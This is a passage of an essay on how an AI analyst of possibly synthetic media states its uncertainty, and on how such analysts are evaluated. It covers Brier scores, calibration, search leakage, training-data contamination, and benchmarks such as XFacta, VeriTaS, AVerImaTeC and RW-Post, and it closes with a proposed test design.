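> There is a roughly even chance that AI generated this video. A detector flagged it, but the buildings match the refinery named in the caption. The video is almost certainly not old footage of another fire. We couldn't establish whether the refinery burned last night. We have low confidence in this evidence because we don't know how well the detector works on smoke and flames. A satellite heat reading, the original file or footage from a second person could change this answer.

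The uncertainty comes first, where a hurried reader will see it. The answer also gives an editor a next step, which "unverified" doesn't. After the satellite reading, the answer could begin "The refinery almost certainly had a fire last night, and this video very likely shows it", and then say that the detector's flag was probably a false alarm.

### Do the numbers claim too much?

Many people will object that figures like 46% and 86% convey false precision. Nobody measured the likelihoods in the refinery case, and a real analyst will often have to guess some of them too. A language model can easily produce such guesses, and a reader who sees "86%" may think it is based on measured data.

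US intelligence agencies have argued for decades about how to express uncertainty. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for how probable a judgement was and letters for confidence in the sources. It dropped the pilot, though some later reports still gave numerical odds. Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the guesswork, and it has caused problems too. The National Intelligence University reports that agencies defined "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence differently, that readers struggled to understand the terms, and that critics accused these labels, too, of false precision.

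Numbers let an analyst test how much a guess matters. The least certain figure in the refinery case is probably the 0.30 chance that a synthetic video would match the landmarks. Before the satellite reading, the probability of "as captioned" is 62% if the true figure is 0.15 and 30% if it is 0.60. So "46%" is far too precise, but the decision to withhold a verdict is sound because the whole range lies between 25% and 80%.

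After the satellite reading, the same test gives a range of 75% to 92%. The verdict now depends on the guess about how often forgers match the landmarks. The analyst should accept the video only if they do so less than about 45% of the time, so it can look for evidence of that rate. An analyst who had only written "probably real" would not have known to look for it.

The objection still applies to what users see. An analyst can calculate with exact figures and then report a term with its range, such as "very likely, roughly 75% to 92%". It should also say which inputs come from tests and which are its own estimates. If nearly all of them are estimates, the range will often be so wide that the analyst should withhold a verdict.

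## How should an AI analyst's judgement of media be tested?

The refinery calculation needed error rates for the detector, the search and the landmark check, and an analyst can get these rates only from tests. The rates will be wrong if a test uses the wrong measure or lets the analyst look up the answer.

### What accuracy hides

Many test sets contain equal numbers of real and fake items, and the headline result is the share of correct answers. Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, *XFacta*, from 1,200 real and 1,200 misleading posts on X, and tested several methods on a sample of 240 posts. The last two columns below are likelihood ratios calculated from their results.

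| Model and evidence | Accuracy | Fake posts caught | Real posts called fake | "Fake" favours fake by | "Real" favours real by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no evidence | 71.7% | 65.0% | 21.7% | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, no evidence | 70.8% | 90.8% | 49.2% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o, searching for the post's text | 87.1% | 76.7% | 2.5% | 31 | 4.2 |

Without evidence, the two models were about equally accurate but made opposite mistakes. GPT-4o called half of the real posts fake, while Gemini missed a third of the fakes. Searching raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 points, but GPT-4o also missed more fakes. Xiao and colleagues attribute these extra misses to authentic photos attached to the wrong event, because the search confirmed the text and the model then accepted the photo too. Despite the higher accuracy, an editor who mostly fears publishing a fake would have been worse off trusting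 GPT-4o's "real" verdicts after the search.

A test should report the error rates for real and synthetic items separately, with the number of items behind each. Users can then estimate how likely a verdict is to be correct, given the share of synthetic items in the media they check. Overall accuracy isn't enough for this, because an analyst that calls everything real is 95% accurate when 5% of items are synthetic.

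### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score distinguishes a verdict given at 51% confidence from one given at 99%, which error rates treat the same. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an item is synthetic and the truth, coded as 1 if the item is synthetic and 0 if it is authentic. Lower scores are better.

| Item | Analyst A | Squared error | Analyst B | Squared error |
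|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90% | 0.01 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| Synthetic | 80% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| Authentic | 20% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Authentic | 60% | 0.36 | 99% | 0.9801 |
| Average | | 0.11 | | 0.25 |

Both analysts got three of the four items right, but B's one confident mistake made its score about as bad as the 0.25 an analyst would get by answering "50%" every time.

The Brier score also gives an analyst no reason to exaggerate. If the analyst believes an item has a 70% chance of being synthetic, it can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%. But the score depends on the base rate. When 5% of items are synthetic, stating "5%" for every item scores 0.05, so testers should publish that baseline score alongside the analyst's.

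*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closely related to the Brier score. Systems rate each claim from −1 (certainly unacceptable as presented) to 1 (certainly acceptable), and the benchmark averages the squared errors. Because this scale is twice as wide as one from 0 to 1, the squared errors are four times as large, and a system that always answers "don't know" scores 1.

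The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. Without web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly sorted 81% of recent claims into three categories, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Claude had the lower squared error, 0.45 against 0.63, presumably because it hedged more. Only 94 of the benchmark's 25,000 claims belong in the middle category, "not enough information", so accuracy counts nearly every hedge as a mistake. Squared error seems the better measure for an analyst that needs to know when to withhold a verdict.

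A calibration curve shows where the analyst's probabilities go wrong, which a single score can't do. The tester groups the answers by stated probability and plots the share of items in each group that turned out to be synthetic. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. If only 70% of the items rated "90%" are synthetic, and 30% of those rated "10%", the line is too flat and the analyst is overconfident. Each group needs plenty of items, because with 20 in a group, the true rate behind a measured 70% could easily be 50% or 90%.

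Xiao and colleagues report average confidence, which is less informative but still useful. On fake posts that used an authentic photo out of context, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time without evidence, with an average confidence of 77. When it searched using questions it had written itself, its accuracy fell to 60% while its average confidence rose to 89. This isn't a proper calibration test, since it covers only fakes and the percentages imply only 48 posts, but the rise in confidence is a bad sign for that way of searching.

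The last measure is the error rate at a fixed level of abstention. The tester lets every analyst skip the same share of items, say the 20% it is least sure of, and counts mistakes on the rest. Without a fixed share, an analyst could look reliable by answering only the easy questions. The choice of skipped items also matters, because an analyst that skips most phone footage and hardly any agency photos may have a low error rate and still be no help with the material people most need checked.

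### Finding the answer or remembering it

If a search tool returns a published fact-check of the item, the test mostly measures whether the analyst can read a verdict. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a benchmark of 4,568 written claims, lists evidence published after the claim as a fault of earlier datasets. Full Fact's trial showed this effect when several chatbots corrected their answers after Full Fact's own articles went online.

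Newer benchmarks try to prevent this leakage. For X-POSE, Papadopoulos and colleagues removed pages from X and other big social networks, partly so that the search couldn't return the Community Note that had supplied the label. They also ran a version with only earlier articles.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organisers supplied a fixed store of web pages for each claim. The organisers kept only pages from before the claim, left out fact-checking sites, and added plausible but irrelevant pages like those a real search would return.

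This safeguard is good but doesn't fully recreate the position of somebody who sees a new post. The organisers could see the reference answers when they wrote some of the search queries, and they added every page the human annotators had used. The store therefore contains what an analyst needs, which is often missing from the real web.

*RW-Post* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also excludes major fact-checking sites, but its cut-off is the date of the fact-check rather than that of the post, so anything published between the two dates can still help the analyst.

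A model may also know the answer from its training. Testers usually try to avoid this by using only claims published after the training data ends. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works, using 901 claims that fact-checkers had published in the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with that in the professional article. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims counted as potentially contaminated because the evidence matched closely on all three of the study's similarity measures.

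Some of those claims concerned old events. For example, a fact-check from December 2025 confirmed that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks in 2022 to avoid disturbing a walrus. Others needed only a little reasoning. Barron Trump was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30, so a model could reject the claim that he had announced a run for the Senate in 2028.

He and colleagues then gave the models web search. All six did better on the contaminated claims than on the rest, and Gemini 3 Flash's macro-F1 was 11 points higher. That model ranked first on the contaminated claims but fourth on the others, where GPT-5.2 led by a fraction of a point.

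Those 11 points may overstate the harm. Working out that Barron Trump is too young is good fact-checking, and claims that a model can settle from memory may be easier. The two groups were similar in topic and style, according to He and colleagues, but they may differ in difficulty. The result is still a good reason to report separately on claims a model can settle from memory, because performance on them is weak evidence of how an analyst handles footage of something new.

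Other evidence on memory is mixed. Rothermel and colleagues found that without web search, the models' average squared error rose from about 0.6 to over 0.8 on claims from after their training data ended. But in the AVerImaTeC competition, most teams did better on the 22 test claims published after one widely used model's training cut-off. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because evidence on recent events is easier to find. However, 22 claims are too few to support a firm conclusion.

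### Items unlike the ones users send

Some dataset makers save effort by pairing authentic news photos with the wrong captions and labelling the pairs misinformation, as in the large dataset NewsCLIPpings. Sniffer, a model trained on NewsCLIPpings, scored 86.5% on a sample of that dataset in Xu and colleagues' test. On the real posts in XFacta, it scored 56.1%, when guessing would give 50%. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a related problem with Factify, a dataset built from news organisations' posts. Models reached 99% to 100% on its refuted claims by exploiting shortcuts in how its makers had labelled the posts.

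Testing on old generators or clean files can also inflate scores, since some detectors fail on newer generators and chatbots may change their verdict when given a screenshot instead of the original file. A benchmark built from social media posts, such as RW-Post, at least includes the platforms' compression. But RW-Post's articles end in 2024, so it can't contain output from generators released since then.

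How a test presents the media also matters. VeriTaS includes 5,334 videos, but most of the models received only five still frames and a transcript of the speech from each, so they could not detect a synthetic voice or an odd movement.

The image in a test question may also add nothing to the analyst's accuracy. Xu and colleagues removed claims for which the image didn't matter, yet GPT-4o-mini was right 84.5% of the time with the text and written evidence, and 83.8% when it also saw the image. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* reports a similar result for other claims. Testers should always run the analyst once without the media. If the score barely changes, the test mainly measures how well the analyst reads text.

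### Single runs and too few authentic items

Rothermel and colleagues ran each system once, which can mislead because models' answers vary between runs, as they did in the portrait study. Chance in the selection of items adds a further margin of about two percentage points either way, given 1,000 claims and an accuracy near 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's 90.5% with web search is therefore too close to Claude Opus 4.6's 89.6% to rank it higher, even before allowing for variation between runs.

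Authentic items are scarce because fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. Only 17 of AVerImaTeC's 945 training and development claims were labelled "supported", as were about 49 of the 352 in its final test. As a rule of thumb, if an analyst makes no mistakes on *n* items, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, which is 6% for those 49. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of authentic items, an analyst must therefore judge at least 300 of them without a mistake.

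Rothermel and colleagues got around the shortage by having models rewrite false claims as true ones while keeping the original picture, which let them balance the benchmark. GPT-5.2 did somewhat better on rewritten true claims than on original ones, but Gemini 3 Pro didn't, so the rewriting doesn't seem to be a reliable clue to the answer. But every picture still comes from a post that somebody thought worth checking, so the benchmark can't measure how often an analyst would wrongly flag an ordinary holiday photo.

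### Four recent benchmarks

The scores below are the best in each benchmark's paper. Stronger models have come out since.

| Benchmark | Size | Labels | Best score | Synthetic media | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTaS | 25,000 claims in 54 languages, with text, images or video | Five ratings from −1 to 1 | Squared error of 0.18, Claude Opus 4.6 with search | Rated separately, but left out of the main score | Partly, through squared error |
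| AVerImaTeC | 1,297 claims with images | Supported, refuted, not enough evidence, conflicting | 0.55, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No separate label | No |
| RW-Post | 1,520 posts with images | True, false, unproven | 57.8% accuracy on the open web | No separate label | No |
| XFacta | 2,400 posts with images | Real or fake, with three kinds of fake | 88.8% accuracy, GPT-4o with search | Labelled "deepfake" | Average confidence only |

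VeriTaS comes closest to covering the three questions an analyst needs to keep separate: whether the media are authentic, whether they show what the claim implies, and whether the claim is true. It rates each one and adds a fourth rating for missing context. The main score is the worst of these ratings, excluding authenticity. That exclusion makes sense because an AI-generated picture can illustrate a true claim, but it means that Claude's result of 0.18 doesn't measure how well it recognises synthetic media.

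The authenticity labels are also the benchmark's weakest. Four models assigned them after reading the fact-checks. Human annotators agreed on which of three categories applied 73% of the time for authenticity, compared with 98% for the main rating. Many disagreements came from awkward cases, such as a staged scene or an authentic screenshot of a fabricated picture.

The AVerImaTeC competition gave credit for a verdict only if the system had also found enough of the evidence that human annotators used. This makes it harder to score well by guessing, which matters because always answering "refuted" would be right 78% of the time. But the automatic evidence score agreed only weakly with human ratings. For how fully the evidence covered the reference, its correlation with human ratings was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two people.

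The competition also gave teams little reason to learn when to withhold a verdict. "Not enough evidence" was the right label for only 6% of the test claims. The winning system got none of these right, and the organisers' simple baseline did best, getting 19% right.

RW-Post is the most useful of the four for finding out why a system fails, because Xu and colleagues used it to test systems under three conditions. GPT-4o-mini was right 31% of the time with only the text of the post, and 84.5% with the evidence that the fact-checkers had cited. A system that used the same model but had to search for evidence itself was right 57.8% of the time, so finding the evidence seems to be a large part of the difficulty. More evidence also made the model less likely to withhold a verdict. It identified 49% of the unproven claims without evidence and 31% with it. RW-Post's main weakness for testing an AI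 analyst is that it labels both fabricated and miscaptioned pictures "false".

XFacta keeps those two apart, but all its real posts come from CNN, Fox News, the Guardian and the BBC, so a model could do well by recognising professional news writing. Its 88.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge an authentic clip that a bystander posts with a badly spelled caption. The breakdown by kind of fake covers only the 240-post sample, and its percentages imply just 29 deepfakes.

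### A test of how far media should move belief

None of these benchmarks measures how much a recording changes an analyst's belief in a claim, or whether that change is the right size. A test could measure both by keeping the claim the same and varying the media.

The designers would start with at least 300 real events that they have authentic recordings of. For each event, they would make a synthetic version and find old footage of a similar event. They would also need false claims illustrated only with synthetic or out-of-context media, because otherwise an analyst could believe every claim and always be right about the event.

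Each recording would then come in three versions, with an accurate provenance signal, with none and with a misleading one. This is what a good analyst should do in each case:

| Media | Accurate signal | No signal | Misleading signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Camera manifest matches the caption: believe the claim much more | Believe it somewhat more, depending on the source | Manifest records a trivial AI edit: check what changed, then mostly ignore it |
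| Synthetic | Generator's watermark: return to the starting belief | Don't treat the missing signal as proof of authenticity | Stolen camera certificate: check whether the issuer has revoked it |
| Out of context | Manifest gives an older date: reject the caption and return to the starting belief | Search for earlier copies | Somebody changed the unsigned date: give it almost no weight |

The analyst would state how probable the claim is before seeing the recording, then again after seeing it, after the provenance check and after each search result. Dividing the odds after an item by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio the analyst implicitly assigned to that item.

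Suppose an analyst gives a claimed event a 20% probability, raises it to 60% after seeing a video, and drops it to 5% after finding a watermark showing that AI generated the whole clip. Unless the analyst had a reason to count the fake against the event, it should have gone back to about 20%. By dropping to 5%, it treated the fake as evidence that the event didn't happen. If the claim is false, this mistake improves the analyst's Brier score. Testing the analyst on true claims accompanied by fake videos would reveal the mistake.

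Test designers should save the search results, including reverse image results, when each post appears, and label the claim later. Filtering by date afterwards is less reliable, since people edit and delete pages. Collecting posts live also means the events are too recent to be in a model's training data. But a synthetic clip made for the test would have no copies online, and the analyst could learn to treat an empty search as a sign of fakery. To prevent this, the designers would have to add invented reposts to the saved results, like those of a fake that had spread, and keep these files off the public web.

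The designers should show the analyst each version several times, each time in a new conversation, and tell it roughly what share of the claims is true. They should calculate the margins of error by event, because nine versions of one event aren't nine independent tests.

Existing studies do parts of this. The AVerImaTeC organisers supply a store of earlier evidence, and Xu and colleagues tested the same posts with and without the image and the evidence. Rothermel and colleagues rate authenticity, context and truth separately. Their rewriting step changes the claim and keeps the picture, but the rewritten claim replaces the original, so the published benchmark doesn't contain both versions. Xiao and colleagues compared average confidence across different kinds of evidence, but in separate runs. NewsGuard showed chatbots the same synthetic videos with and without Sora's visible logo.

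None of the four benchmarks tests the same claim with authentic, synthetic and out-of-context media, varies the provenance signals, or records how strongly the AI believes the claim after each item. Assembling the media for each claim would probably take the most work, because somebody has to find or make every set. Recording belief would need only a few extra questions, which could be added to the existing benchmarks now.

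Even the full test couldn't establish how often people fabricate footage of a particular kind of event, because the designers choose how many fakes to include. An analyst would still have to estimate that rate from footage circulating outside the test.
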